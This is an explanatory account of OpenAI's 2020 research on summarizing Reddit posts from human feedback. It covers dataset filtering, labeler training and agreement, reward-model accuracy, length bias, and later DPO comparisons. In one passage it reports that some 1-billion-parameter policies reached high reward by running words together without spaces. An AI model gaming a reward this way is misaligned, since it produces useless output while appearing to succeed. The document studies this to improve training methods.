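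The 2020 labelers rated simple copying poorly on TL;DR, whereas the 2019 labelers had preferred lead-3, which copies the first three sentences, to the TL;DR references 97% of the time. Between the two studies, the team removed many bad references, set a different length limit, rewrote the instructions and trained its own labelers. Nobody tested these changes separately, so it is unknown how much each contributed to the reversal.

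Reddit users write their posts with little moderation, and some of the material is offensive or reflects harmful social biases. The team warned that its models could therefore write offensive or biased summaries, and recommended studying the possible harms before anyone used the models in a product.

### From three million posts to 123,169

In 2017, Völske and colleagues built a summarization dataset from about 3 million Reddit posts and the TL;DRs that the posters had written for them. The summaries were free, and each poster knew what their post was meant to say. But nobody had asked the posters to summarize well, and many of them joked or added something that wasn't in the post.

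Stiennon and colleagues kept about 4% of the posts. They first filtered the posts themselves:

- They removed nearly 20,000 exact duplicates, and they dropped comments, keeping only posts that started a discussion.
- They kept only posts from a list of 29 subreddits (Reddit's topic forums) that the general public can understand.
- They removed posts whose titles began with words like "Edit" or "Update", since these usually continue an earlier post and make little sense without it.
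- They used simple rules to remove posts on certain topics, such as graphic sex and suicide.
- They removed posts of more than 512 tokens, so that the text would fit into the models' input. That is a little under 400 words.

This left 287,790 posts, which the team used for reinforcement learning. For the supervised baseline, the team also filtered the summaries. It removed those that began with words like "Edit" or "P.S.", those with too much profanity, and those shorter than 24 or longer than 48 tokens. 43% of the posts passed, leaving the final 123,169. The team held back about 5% of these for validation. It used 1,913 of the validation posts to choose between models during development, and excluded them from its published evaluations.

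The team limited the length of the reference summaries for two reasons. Its human-feedback models tended to write summaries close to the maximum length, and it wanted enough references of similar length for a fair comparison. It had also noticed that summaries of fewer than 16 tokens were usually bad. The team later checked the filtering with its reward model, and the discarded summaries scored more than 0.5 points lower on average than the ones it kept. By the formula given earlier, a discarded summary would lose to a kept one about 62% of the time if both summarized the same post. This check was not independent, because the reward model was trained on the judgments of labelers who had seen only references from the filtered set. Still, the filtering probably made the experiment harder for the models, since their summaries were compared with better references than an average Reddit user writes.

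The posts that remained cover a narrow range of subjects.

| Subreddit | Posts in the training set | Share |
|---|---|---|
| relationships | 63,324 | 54.3% |
| AskReddit | 15,440 | 13.2% |
| relationship_advice | 8,691 | 7.4% |
| tifu (embarrassing stories) | 7,685 | 6.6% |
| dating_advice | 2,849 | 2.4% |
| personalfinance | 2,312 | 2.0% |
| 23 others | 16,421 | 14.1% |

About two thirds of the posts are about relationships, including some from a small forum about break-ups. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that this subject is fairly specific and raises doubts about how general their models are, which is one reason the test on news was important. The subject also made labeling easier, since most adults can follow a story about a quarrel with a boyfriend. Only 283 posts are medical questions, which they might struggle with.

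### How the labelers worked

The team defined its goal as producing summaries of fewer than 48 tokens that were "as good as possible, according to our judgments", meaning the judgments of the researchers. The researchers could not make enough comparisons themselves, so they hired labelers and wanted them to choose as the researchers would have. In 2019, the labelers had developed their own standard, and most of the new procedure was meant to keep that from happening again.

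The researchers began by comparing many summaries themselves. They then hired a few labelers, discussed the cases where they disagreed, and wrote instructions for a larger group. OpenAI hired about 80 people in all, through the freelancing site Upwork and two labeling companies, Scale and Lionbridge. It paid them by the hour, not by the comparison, so they did not earn more by rushing.

New labelers went through paid training on a shared set of summaries. For some comparisons, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough, and later dismissed the weakest. The instructions listed six qualities to judge, most important first: whether the summary captures the essence of the post, is clear, is accurate, serves the same purpose as the post, is concise, and keeps the post's style. A labeler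 who put essence first would reject a copied summary that was accurate but missed the point.

Before seeing the post, labelers read each summary and wrote down what they thought it meant. A vague summary can easily seem clear to someone who already knows the story, and the team found that this step brought out ambiguities that labelers might otherwise have missed. It probably also made labelers less tempted by the shortcut suspected in 2019, checking whether sentences were copied from the post, because they had to work out what the summary meant before they could compare it with the post.

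The labelers then read the post and marked their choice on a 9-point scale, from confident in one summary to confident in the other. The team trained the reward model only on which summary they preferred, and used their confidence to check the data. To test reward models, the team kept only the comparisons in which labelers were confident enough to agree with the researchers about 80% of the time.

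The switch to batches left time for checks. Between 10% and 20% of the questions each labeler answered came from a shared pool, so the researchers could compare labelers and show them where they disagreed. The researchers took labelers' questions in a chat room, held office hours and sometimes talked to labelers by video. Most batches also included comparisons between the supervised baseline's summaries and the references. If labelers' standards had gradually changed, the rate at which they preferred the references would have changed too, but it stayed about constant.

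### How often people agreed

Two people choosing at random between two summaries would agree half the time. The table gives the team's main figures, which exclude cases where someone had no preference. The margins are one standard error.

| Who was compared | Which summaries | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Labeler and researcher | Two from the 1.3-billion-parameter supervised baseline | 77% ± 2 |
| Two researchers | The same | 73% ± 4 |
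| Labeler and researcher | All training comparisons (estimate) | 73% ± 3 |
| Two labelers | Training comparisons | 72% |
| Labeler and researcher | Comparisons behind the main Reddit result | 73% ± 3 |

The labelers agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. The four-point difference in the first two rows is within the margin of error, so it does not show that the labelers understood the researchers better than the researchers did. The similar rates do show that the labelers were no longer following a clearly different standard, as the 2019 labelers apparently had. But the team had trained the labelers to agree with it and dismissed some who did not, so the high agreement shows only that the labelers had learned the researchers' idea of a good summary. It does not show whether other readers would share that idea. For tasks on which people disagree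 about the right behaviour, Stiennon and colleagues thought that researchers should probably not set the standard.

A single choice was still fairly unreliable. On comparisons that several people had labeled, taking the majority of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. A simple model shows why the improvement is so small. Suppose that every pair contains a better summary, and that each person, labeler or researcher, independently picks it with probability p. Two people agree when they are both right or both wrong:

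agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Agreement of 72% corresponds to a p of about 0.83, meaning each person is right about 83% of the time. The majority of three such people is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), or about 92% of the time. That majority would agree with a single researcher in about 78% of cases, close to the 77% the team found. In this model, even a perfect label would match a researcher's choice only 83% of the time, so the agreement figure understates how much the majority vote improves the labels.

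Real comparisons vary in difficulty, contrary to the model's assumption. The best labelers agreed with researchers on about 85% of the easiest pairs, while the weakest labelers agreed with them on about 65% of the hardest. The easiest pairs compared a supervised model's summary with the reference, and the hardest compared two summaries from the same human-feedback model. Two labelers agreed with each other on only 60% (±6 points) of pairs from the 6.7-billion-parameter human-feedback model, compared with 71% of pairs from the supervised baseline of the same size. As the human-feedback model improved, each comparison gave the team less information about which summary was better.

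The post about the wedding dress shows why careful people disagree. One summary mentioned the woman's worries about her bridal party but also stated that she was having doubts about trying on dresses, which she never quite says. The other said only that she expected to cry and offend her mother-in-law, which was accurate but left out most of the post. Four labelers chose the first summary and three the second. The researchers picked this case out of ten to illustrate the conflict between accuracy and coverage, so it is not typical. Still, it qualifies their remark that errors in summaries are easy to spot, because the error here is a small exaggeration, and a labeler who noticed it could still reasonably prefer that summary.

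Researchers agreed with one another about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and 80% on the easiest, but about 95% of the time after discussing the comparisons together. Through discussion, they either noticed things one of them had overlooked or persuaded each other to adopt the same priorities. Either way, having several people discuss every pair would produce better judgments, but it would cost more.

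OpenAI's team usually collected one label per comparison, to get through as many comparisons as possible. Its results gave it some reason to accept noisy labels. The reward model became less accurate when the team removed low-confidence choices from the training data, and leaving out the labelers who agreed least with the others did not help either.

### Were the labels cheap?

The texts were short and required no expert knowledge. A post of 400 words takes about two minutes to read, and the summaries take a few seconds each. Most of the 21 labelers who answered a voluntary survey had a university degree, but nothing suggests that the work required one. The instructions included a table of Reddit slang for people who did not know the site.

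Stiennon and colleagues nevertheless describe their data collection as expensive compared with earlier work. The training set took thousands of hours of labelers' time and a significant amount of the researchers' own. They give no exact total, but the set contains 64,832 comparisons, so 5,000 hours of labeling would mean 4.6 minutes per comparison. At 2,000 hours it would be just under two minutes, which is hardly enough to read a long post, and at 9,000 hours more than eight. Each comparison produced one choice between two summaries, which is at most one bit of information, so all the choices together would fit into about 8 kilobytes.

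Judging was much quicker in the 2017 experiments than in the summarization work. The evaluator of the simulated backflip made about 900 comparisons in less than an hour, or about one every four seconds. Each comparison of summaries took 4.6 minutes, about 70 times as long, and the team needed about 70 times as many comparisons. The 2019 style tasks, which used much shorter texts, were also less demanding.

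The number of choices hardly changed between the two summarization projects. The main 2019 models each learned from 60,000, though labelers then chose among four summaries at a time, compared with two in 2020. The 2020 team spent more on each choice, through training, written interpretations, feedback and hourly pay. Because the models were also bigger in 2020 and other things changed, it is impossible to say how much the better labels achieved on their own. But the researchers blamed the quality of the 2019 labels, and they did not think they could get good ones without paying for the extra work.

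The cost also limited what the experiment could prove. A fair comparison with imitation would have given both methods the same amount of human time, with labelers spending thousands of hours writing excellent summaries to train a supervised model. Stiennon and colleagues call this "prohibitively expensive" and did not do it. Their supervised baseline learned from free summaries by Reddit users, while the human-feedback models also benefited from thousands of hours of work by trained labelers. The comparison therefore can't show whether a model learns more from a labeler's choice between two summaries than from a summary the same labeler might have written in the same time.

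Judging a long report or a difficult program can clearly be easier than writing one, and people often justify comparisons on those grounds. For a forty-token summary, the advantage may be small, since the labeler has to read and understand the post either way, and the 2020 labelers also had to write down what each summary meant to them. Stiennon and colleagues claim the advantage only for future work, where they expect learning from comparisons to scale better to tasks whose good examples take great skill or a lot of time to produce.

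After the labeling, using the reward model to train the 6.7-billion-parameter policy with reinforcement learning took about 320 GPU-days, equivalent to running one graphics processor for 320 days. A team with the same labels could have used much less computing power by training a smaller policy, or by using best-of-N instead of reinforcement learning.

Summaries of Reddit posts were thus hard to evaluate by formula but manageable for people, though people still disagreed on more than a quarter of the comparisons. The labels were expensive compared with those for backflips and cheerful sentences, and Reddit users had written their own summaries for free. But OpenAI expected to need judgments later that would cost much more. In the highlights from Arize AI, Ouyang gave the example of a model that reviews code changes. A contractor might need a very long time to decide whether a review was good,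 and might not be able to decide at all, whereas a labeler judging summaries of a Reddit post could read all the relevant evidence in two minutes.

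## The Reddit result: smaller models preferred to larger imitators

To measure the effect of the labels, Stiennon and colleagues had each model summarize Reddit posts it had not seen in training. Labelers compared each summary with the one the post's author had written and picked the better one. A model's score is the share of these comparisons it won, so a score of 50% means labelers liked its summaries as much as the authors' own.

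| Model | How it learned | Preferred to the author's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised baseline, about 13 billion parameters | Imitating reference summaries | 43% |
| Human-feedback model, 1.3 billion | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 61% |
| Human-feedback model, 6.7 billion | The same | 70% |

The smaller human-feedback model did much better than a supervised model about ten times its size. It writes these summaries without the reward model, which supplied scores only during training.

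OpenAI gives the large supervised model's size as 12 billion parameters, while the paper's appendix gives 13 billion. Both figures probably describe the same model. The appendix lists 40 layers with a width of 5,120, and the usual estimate (12 × layers × width², plus the table that represents the vocabulary) comes to about 12.8 billion parameters.

The scores come from comparing the models' summaries with the references, not with each other's. If labelers' choices follow the Bradley-Terry rule described earlier, the large supervised model would lose to the 1.3-billion-parameter human-feedback model about 67% of the time and to the 6.7-billion-parameter one about 76% of the time.

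Disagreement among labelers also pulls every score toward 50%. In these comparisons, two labelers agreed 73% of the time. Under the simple model of agreement used earlier, each labeler would then pick the better summary about 84% of the time, so a model that always wrote the better summary would score only about 84%. By this calculation, a model that scored 70% wrote the better summary for about 80% of the posts, one that scored 61% did so for about 66%, and one that scored 43% did so for about 40%.

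Two details of the setup affect how fair the comparison was. All the models wrote at a temperature of zero, meaning they always chose the most probable next token. The team had found that this worked better than more random sampling, and it gives the supervised models some protection against the careless examples they had learned from. But the supervised baselines were at a disadvantage because the team had trained them at lower numerical precision than the human-feedback models (16 bits per parameter instead of 32) and forgot to correct for this before the evaluation. Stiennon and colleagues estimate that the correction would have helped the baselines less than making them 20% larger, which is small next to a tenfold difference in size.

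### How much of the lead was length

Labelers tended to prefer longer summaries, and the human-feedback models wrote close to the 48-token limit, so length could explain some of the models' success. Whether that counts against them depends on the summary's purpose, since some readers may want more detail and others less to read.

To estimate the effect, the team fitted a logistic regression to its comparisons. The regression predicts which of two summaries a labeler will choose from two pieces of information, which policies wrote them and how their lengths compare. One way to write it is

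P(A preferred to B) = σ(s_A − s_B + c · log(L_A/L_B))

Here s_A and s_B are the strengths of the two policies, L_A and L_B are the lengths of the two summaries, and c measures how much labelers favour length. This is the Bradley-Terry rule with an added term for length. When two summaries are equally long, the logarithm of their length ratio is 0, so the added term disappears. The team set that term to zero to predict how often labelers would prefer each model if its summaries were as long as the references.

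For the 6.7-billion-parameter human-feedback model, the score fell from 70% to 65%. In log-odds, the units of the formula, it fell from 0.85 to 0.62, so the estimated effect of length is 0.23. If the model's summaries were typically 25% longer than the references, for example, c would be about 1, and doubling the length of a summary would double the odds that a labeler chose it.

Length accounts for more of the model's lead over the supervised baseline of the same size, about a third according to Stiennon and colleagues. If that baseline scored about 43%, like the larger one, the lead was 27 points and length accounts for 9 of them. Adjusting for length lowered the human-feedback model's score by only five points, so it must also have raised the supervised model's score by about four. That would happen if the supervised model's summaries were shorter than the references.

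The regression assumes that extra length helps every policy equally, but the ratings of news articles suggest otherwise, since quality rose more with length for lead-3 than for the references. The team also compared quality at different summary lengths, which does not rely on this assumption. The 6.7-billion-parameter human-feedback model did better than both the supervised baseline and the references across the whole range of lengths.

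The adjustment may overcorrect. If a summary is longer because it includes a fact the reader needs, labelers have a good reason to prefer it, but the regression attributes that preference to length.

### What labelers liked about the summaries

A win rate does not show what was better about a summary, so labelers also rated summaries from 1 to 7 on four scales:

- Coverage is how much of the important information the summary includes.
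- Accuracy is whether the post supports what the summary states. Any unsupported statement, however small, limited the score to 5.
- Coherence is how easy the summary is to understand on its own.
- Overall quality is how well the summary represents the post, all things considered.

The human-feedback models beat the supervised baselines on all four measures of quality, most clearly on coverage. All the models scored high on coherence, so those scores did little to distinguish them, while models with better coverage generally had better overall scores too. Labelers gave the top overall score of 7 to 45% of the summaries by the 6.7-billion-parameter human-feedback model, compared with 23% of the reference summaries and 20% of the summaries by the supervised baseline of the same size.

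One post in the paper is by a 20-year-old woman with two jobs. She forgot to give her boss at one job her schedule from the other, so the boss left her off the week's rota. She wants to make up for the mistake, but the boss is intimidating and likes to say that employees should be scared of her. The ratings were as follows.

| Summary | Overall | Accuracy | Coherence | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
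| Reference, by the author of the post | 6 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Human-feedback model, 6.7 billion | 5 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Human-feedback model, 1.3 billion | 5 | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Supervised baseline, 6.7 billion | 3 | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| First two sentences of the post | 3 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Title of the post | 2 | 7 | 7 | 3 |

In the supervised model's summary, the boss had put her down for the wrong week. This reads well but is false, and training on imitation does little to discourage such errors. Both human-feedback models summarized the story correctly but left out that the boss was frightening, a detail in the author's own summary. The two copied texts were perfectly accurate and coherent but scored low because they left out what had happened. Labelers in 2019 had often rewarded this kind of copying.

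The paper includes ratings for two more posts. On one, the supervised model essentially repeated the title and got a 2 overall, while both human-feedback models got a 7. On the other, all three got a 7. The supervised model could therefore write good summaries, and human feedback may have helped partly by making them more common.

Labelers clearly preferred the human-feedback models to the supervised ones, but more copying does not explain the preference. On the word-pair measure used earlier for T5, the 6.7-billion-parameter human-feedback model's summaries overlapped with the posts by 46.0%, slightly less than the supervised baseline's 48.9%. The 1.3-billion-parameter model copied a little more than its baseline, 53.3% against 49.0%. Pretrained models that had seen only a few example summaries copied far more, between 61% and 76%. On ROUGE, the human-feedback models scored slightly lower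 than the supervised ones, despite being preferred.

Labelers preferred the models' summaries to the human ones, but OpenAI did not claim that its models had reached human level. Reddit users had written the human summaries for their own posts, and a careful writer could do better. The models also made factual errors, and more than half of the best model's summaries received less than a perfect overall score.

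### Whether the gain needed reinforcement learning

PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm, could optimize any score for whole summaries, and a reward model could be useful without PPO. The Reddit result shows that the two worked together, but it does not show that both were necessary.

In a simpler scheme, someone who sees a wrong name in a summary could mark it, and training could make that name less probable in that place. This should work well for invented facts, which are often only a word or two long. It would work less well for a summary that misses the point of the post, because every word in it may be right. Labelers had instructions to prioritize the essence of the post, and the models improved most in coverage, so judgments of whole summaries were probably worth collecting.

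The case for PPO is weaker. Labelers rated summaries from best-of-N and PPO about equally when both had the same average reward, which suggests that the reward model was responsible for most of the improvement in quality. PPO added a policy that needs to write only one summary per post.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, removed the reinforcement learning and the separate reward model as well. Their method, DPO, starts from the exact solution given earlier for a reward with a KL penalty. In that solution the best policy gives each summary its baseline probability multiplied by e^(r/β) and divided by a number Z(x), which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

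r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x)/π_SFT(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is a sum over every summary the model could write, so nobody can compute it in practice. But it depends only on the post. Two summaries of the same post have the same Z(x), and the Bradley-Terry rule uses only the difference between their rewards, so the term cancels. What remains is a loss that depends on the policy alone:

loss = −log σ(β log[π(y_preferred|x)/π_SFT(y_preferred|x)] − β log[π(y_rejected|x)/π_SFT(y_rejected|x)])

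This is the reward model's loss with the policy's probabilities in place of the score. Training makes the preferred summary more probable relative to the rejected one, with the largest changes on pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. It doesn't require generating summaries from the policy, which saves much of the computing that PPO requires.

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on TL;DR, using OpenAI's comparisons and GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters already trained to imitate Reddit summaries. GPT-4, a later OpenAI model, preferred DPO's summaries to the references about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. DPO's best result also beat best-of-N's. PPO was more sensitive to temperature, and at high temperatures its summaries could become as poor as those of GPT-J without fine-tuning.

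Human volunteers also compared three sets of summaries with those that PPO wrote at a temperature of zero. The table shows how often each set won according to the volunteers and to GPT-4 with two prompts. The simple prompt asked which summary better covered the important information, and the other also asked which was more concise.

| Summaries compared with PPO at temperature 0 | Volunteers | GPT-4, simple prompt | GPT-4, also asked about conciseness |
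|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, temperature 0.25 | 58% | 47% | 54% |
| Imitation only, temperature 0.25 | 43% | 27% | 32% |
| PPO, temperature 1 | 17% | 13% | 12% |

GPT-4 chose PPO's summaries over DPO's more often with the simple prompt, and DPO's more often with the other prompt. Rafailov and colleagues found that with the simple prompt GPT-4 chose longer and more repetitive summaries than people do, and they used the second prompt for their main results. Length could therefore determine which method won, as it had accounted for part of OpenAI's lead. The volunteers preferred DPO in 58% of 272 responses. If the responses were independent and opinion was evenly split between the methods, a result at least that high would occur less than 1% of the time.

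With β = 0.05, a DPO policy can represent a one-point difference in reward between two summaries only by shifting their relative probability by 20 nats, a factor of about 485 million. A separate reward model can represent the same difference by changing a single output number. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, trained both kinds of model on the same comparisons in the same order. The reward implied by DPO predicted labelers' choices less accurately than the ordinary reward model did at all three model sizes, with four random starting points for each. They suggest two possible causes: the large probability shifts DPO requires, and the fact that its loss applies to every token while the reward model's applies only to the last.

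Later researchers have used TL;DR to compare versions of DPO with one another, mostly finding small differences. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) adds a margin based on how much better labelers thought one summary was than the other. The new version beat ordinary DPO in 48% to 62% of direct comparisons across five temperatures, with GPT-4 as the judge. *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (2024) tested several loss functions on a 7-billion-parameter model. DPO and one alternative did best on three of four measures, with similar results. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) reports that its method, BPO, beat two other families of DPO-like losses at every temperature. These experiments refine a way of learning from comparisons without reinforcement learning, but they provide less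 evidence about what PPO could achieve with equal effort.

### The same people taught and judged

OpenAI's labelers made the comparisons that trained the reward model, and they also judged the final summaries. The supervised baselines were trained only on summaries by Reddit users, so it is not surprising that the labelers preferred a model trained on their own choices. Ziegler and colleagues had warned in 2019 about using the same labelers for training and evaluation.

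The length of the summaries shows that this was also a real problem in 2020. Labelers liked longer summaries, the policy learned to write them, and labelers then rewarded it for doing so. The team knew to measure length, so they could adjust for it in a regression, but they could not adjust for a preference that nobody had noticed.

The researchers agreed with the labelers about as often as they agreed with one another, so it is unlikely that the models were merely exploiting careless labeling. But the researchers had taught the labelers what to look for, so the result is good evidence that the models learned OpenAI's standard and weaker evidence that other readers would see the same improvement.

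Rafailov and colleagues' volunteers provide a partial check on OpenAI's result, since they had not supplied the training labels. They chose the PPO summaries over those of a model trained only by imitation 57% of the time. This agrees with OpenAI's result, but the lead is smaller than OpenAI's figures would suggest, and with 122 responses it is only about one and a half standard errors from an even split. The models also differed from OpenAI's, and the PPO model may have been weaker. GPT-4 chose the PPO summaries 68% or 73% of the time, depending on the prompt, so studies that use it as their only judge may overstate how much this kind of training improves on imitation.

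### Whether better examples would have done as well

The supervised baselines' second disadvantage was the quality of their training summaries, only 23% of which labelers rated perfect. The team could not afford a baseline trained on summaries its labelers had written with care, so the effect of better examples is unknown.

Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-J to imitate only the summaries that labelers preferred in OpenAI's comparisons, and it did not significantly improve on ordinary imitation. This may be because more than half of the comparisons involved only reference summaries and two early supervised baselines, with 750 million and 1.3 billion parameters. The better of two such summaries is often mediocre, so a model that imitates it learns to write mediocre summaries. A model that learns from the difference between the two can go further in the direction that labelers preferred.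 This shows that comparisons contain useful information beyond the preferred text, but it does not show how training on them would compare with training on summaries that a trained labeler had written with care.

In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) studied how to divide a fixed number of training examples between imitation and comparisons. They trained mainly Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, two open models, on 100 to 20,000 examples. For summarization, the examples to imitate were Reddit users' own summaries, and the comparisons were OpenAI's. The models learned first by imitation and then by DPO, with each stage using anywhere from none to all of the examples.

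Imitation alone worked best with fewer than 1,000 examples. With more, it was better to use a growing share for comparisons. On summarization, 5,000 examples with a quarter used for imitation did about as well as 20,000 with three quarters used for imitation. Models that skipped imitation and went straight to DPO did worse, though on summarization the larger ones eventually improved with enough comparisons.

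These results favour OpenAI's choice to collect tens of thousands of comparisons, but they don't supply the missing baseline, mainly because Raghavendra and colleagues' models imitated the same casual Reddit summaries as OpenAI's baselines did. In their main experiment, they also counted examples, which treats a summary and a comparison as equally expensive. When they looked at unequal costs, an example for imitation cost about twice as much as a comparison for mathematics problems that GPT-4o answered, but the ratio could be quite different for human summaries.

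### What had changed since 2019

The 2019 and 2020 projects used about the same number of comparisons, so quantity does not explain why the later one succeeded. But the team changed the labels, the model size, the timing of the labeling, the policy's starting point and the filtering of posts all at once, and never ran an experiment that changed only one of them.

The 2020 models probably did not copy because they started from a supervised baseline. The combined model of 2019 also started from one and rarely copied, but most of its summaries were inaccurate, so starting from a supervised baseline was not enough to produce good summaries.

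Collecting labels in batches probably did not help directly, since online collection had produced better summaries than batch collection in 2019. If batches helped, they did so by making better labels possible.

With the same labels, increasing model size from 1.3 to 6.7 billion parameters raised the win rate from 61% to 70%. Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they rebuilt the whole pipeline with open models from the Pythia family. They chose summarization over the more general task of following instructions because summaries are short and their faults are easier to see. GPT-3.5, which served as the judge, preferred the summaries from their best 6.9-billion-parameter model to the reference summaries nearly 80% of the time. That figure is not comparable with OpenAI's 70%, because the judge was different. Their 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter models also outperformed the 1.3-billion-parameter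 model that OpenAI had released.

The smallest 2020 models, with 1 billion parameters, were unreliable. Their reward models predicted labelers' choices 62.8% of the time, compared with 68.9% for the largest, and agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of comparisons. In two of the training runs at this size, the policy reached a high reward by running words together without spaces, and GPT-3.5 preferred its summaries to the references less than 20% of the time. The 2019 models were smaller still, with 774 million parameters.

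Size does not fully explain the result either. OpenAI's 1.3-billion-parameter model was less than twice the size of the 2019 models, and trained labelers still preferred its summaries to the references. OpenAI also tuned its model more carefully than Huang and colleagues, who used one learning rate (the size of each adjustment in training) for everything. OpenAI tried at least seven for its reward models, trained between 3 and 10 versions from different random starting points, and kept the best.

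Better labels remain a likely cause, and the one the researchers emphasized, but the evidence is indirect. The 2020 labelers agreed with the researchers far more often than the 2019 labelers had, but part of that increase came from choosing between two summaries instead of four, which makes agreement by chance more likely. A direct test would be to train the same model twice with the 2020 procedure, once on closely supervised labels and once on labels collected under the 2019 rules.

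## What the reward model had learned

The policy learned only from the reward model's scores, so any fault in those scores could affect its summaries. Stiennon and colleagues therefore tested the reward model separately. They measured how often it picked the same summary as a person, and how its scores changed when someone altered a summary in a known way.

### Predicting what labelers would choose

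The team compared predictors of human choice on pairs of summaries from the same model, both sampled at a temperature of 0.7. With summaries from different models, a predictor could do well just by detecting which model was better. The table shows how often each predictor's choice matched a labeler's.

| Predictor | Pairs from the 1.3B supervised baseline | Pairs from the 6.7B supervised baseline | Pairs from the 6.7B human-feedback model |
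|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of at least three other labelers | 74.4% | 73.1% | 66.0% |
| Reward model, 6.7B | 70.8% | 69.7% | 62.3% |
| Another labeler | 68.6% | 70.8% | 60.4% |
| Reward model, 1.3B | 65.8% | 67.5% | 57.4% |
| Higher probability under the 6.7B supervised baseline | 61.9% | 54.3% | 47.3% |
| More copying from the post | 58.0% | 56.4% | 52.7% |
| Higher ROUGE | 57.7% | 56.9% | 49.9% |
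| Greater length | 54.4% | 56.9% | 55.8% |

Most of these figures have standard errors of one to three points. In the last column, the standard error is 5.9 points for another labeler and 7.6 for the majority.

The larger reward model predicted a labeler's choice about as well as a second labeler did. It also agreed with the researchers as often as the labelers did, at 78%. It could match individual labelers because it had learned from the choices of dozens of people, whose individual mistakes partly cancel out. A majority vote among labelers also reduces the effect of individual mistakes, and it agreed with the researchers more often than the reward model did, at 84%.

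ROUGE predicted labelers' preferences little better than chance, and on the first set of pairs it did no better than picking the summary that copied more. The supervised baseline's probabilities also predicted them poorly. Every extra token lowers the probability of a whole summary, so this predictor chose the shorter summary about 72% of the time, while labelers slightly favored the longer one. Calculating the probabilities with a larger supervised model did not reliably help.

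### Why better summaries are harder to rank

Nearly every predictor, including people, did worse on the human-feedback model's summaries. When a weak model writes a pair of summaries, one often gets a name wrong or misses the point, which makes the choice easy. Training against the reward model makes such summaries rarer, so a labeler more often has to choose between two decent ones with different small faults.

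The Bradley-Terry rule gives a rough idea of the change. If every pair had the same gap in quality, 70.8% agreement between two labelers would imply a gap of about 1.5 points, and 60.4% agreement would imply a gap of about 1.0. The second figure is very uncertain, and real gaps vary from pair to pair, but the direction of the change is clear.

The reward model was also at a disadvantage because the policy had trained against its scores and had already learned to avoid many of the faults it could detect. The remaining differences between summaries were more likely to be ones that the reward model misjudged or missed. The reward model still did better than chance, perhaps partly because about 8,700 of its training comparisons were between two summaries by the same earlier human-feedback policy.

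ROUGE probably failed here for a different reason. Labelers already preferred this model's summaries to the references, so a summary closer to the reference was no more likely to be the better one.

### More labels or a larger model

The team also trained seven reward models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model size raised it by about 1.8. Over the whole range, accuracy rose about 3 points with eight times the data and 11 points with a model 81 times as large.

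At these rates, moving from 1.3 to 6.7 billion parameters should add about 4.3 points. The gains in the table above are 5.0, 2.2 and 4.9 points, an average of 4.0. To get the same improvement from labels alone, OpenAI would have needed about 15 times as many comparisons, or nearly a million, if the trend had continued. Because labeling was expensive, a larger model was probably the more practical way to improve accuracy.

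Neither trend can continue indefinitely, because the labels are noisy. Under the simple model of agreement used earlier, even a perfect reward model would match a single labeler's choice on the first set of pairs only about 80% of the time.

Huang and colleagues found a similar effect of size in their open models, about 2.2 points per doubling. They also point out that OpenAI's validation set is a demanding test because it contains 241 different pairings of the policies that wrote the summaries, while the training set contains only 47. A reward model therefore has to judge many pairings that were not in its training data.

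### Edits that improve a summary

Agreement rates measure how often the reward model was right, but not which features of a summary affected its scores. To find out, the team asked labelers to improve existing summaries with as few changes as possible. Other labelers then compared the two versions without knowing which had been edited. Because most of the text stayed the same, any difference in the reward model's scores had to come from the few words that had changed.

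The percentages for these tests differ slightly between the paper's main text and its appendix, with no explanation. The figures below come from the appendix tables, which are more detailed.

| Effect of the edit on length | People preferred the edit | 6.7B reward model preferred it | 1.3B reward model preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter | 76.2% | 66.0% | 63.6% |
| Longer | 88.6% | 89.2% | 86.8% |
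| All edits | 85.6% | 83.7% | 81.2% |

Overall, the larger reward model recognized improvements almost as often as people did. Some of the edits changed only a word or two. In a summary about a crush, a labeler corrected "I don't like her" to "I still like her". This raised the score by 0.64, meaning the model predicted a 65% chance that the corrected version would be preferred to the original.

The reward model also made mistakes on edits of this kind. In one post, a friend smashed the writer's phone after seeing a picture of a tarantula. A labeler corrected the end of the summary from losing "a good friend" to losing a good phone, and the score fell by 0.64. The score moved in the right direction in six of the seven such examples in the paper. The team drew these examples at random from small edits that had changed the score by more than 0.5, so they do not show how often a small correction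 affects the score.

### Summaries made worse on purpose

The team also built pairs in which one summary was meant to be clearly worse. The table shows how often each reward model gave the better summary the higher score.

| Intended better summary | Intended worse summary | 1.3B reward model | 6.7B reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original summary | The same with the people's roles reversed | 93.1% | 97.4% |
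| First three sentences of the post | The same sentences, shuffled | 68.1% | 75.5% |
| Three random sentences in their original order | The same sentences, shuffled | 60.8% | 76.1% |
| Title of the post | Title of another post in the same subreddit | 98.8% | 97.2% |
| Title of the post | The title repeated twice | 84.6% | 58.4% |
| Reference summary (r/tifu only) | The reference plus "What should I do?" | 34.3% | 74.5% |
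| Reference summary | First two sentences of the post | 71.0% | 73.8% |
| Reference summary | First three sentences of the post | 63.0% | 56.4% |

Reversing the roles changes who did what to whom but keeps almost all the words. ROUGE-1 cannot detect this kind of change, as the example of the dog and the man showed, but both reward models nearly always did. Shuffling changes only the order of the sentences. The reward models detected this less often, though some texts may read almost as well in a different order. Replacing the title with one from the same subreddit tests whether the reward model's score depends on how well a summary matches its post or only on whether it fits the subreddit's usual subject matter. The score clearly depended on the match with the post.

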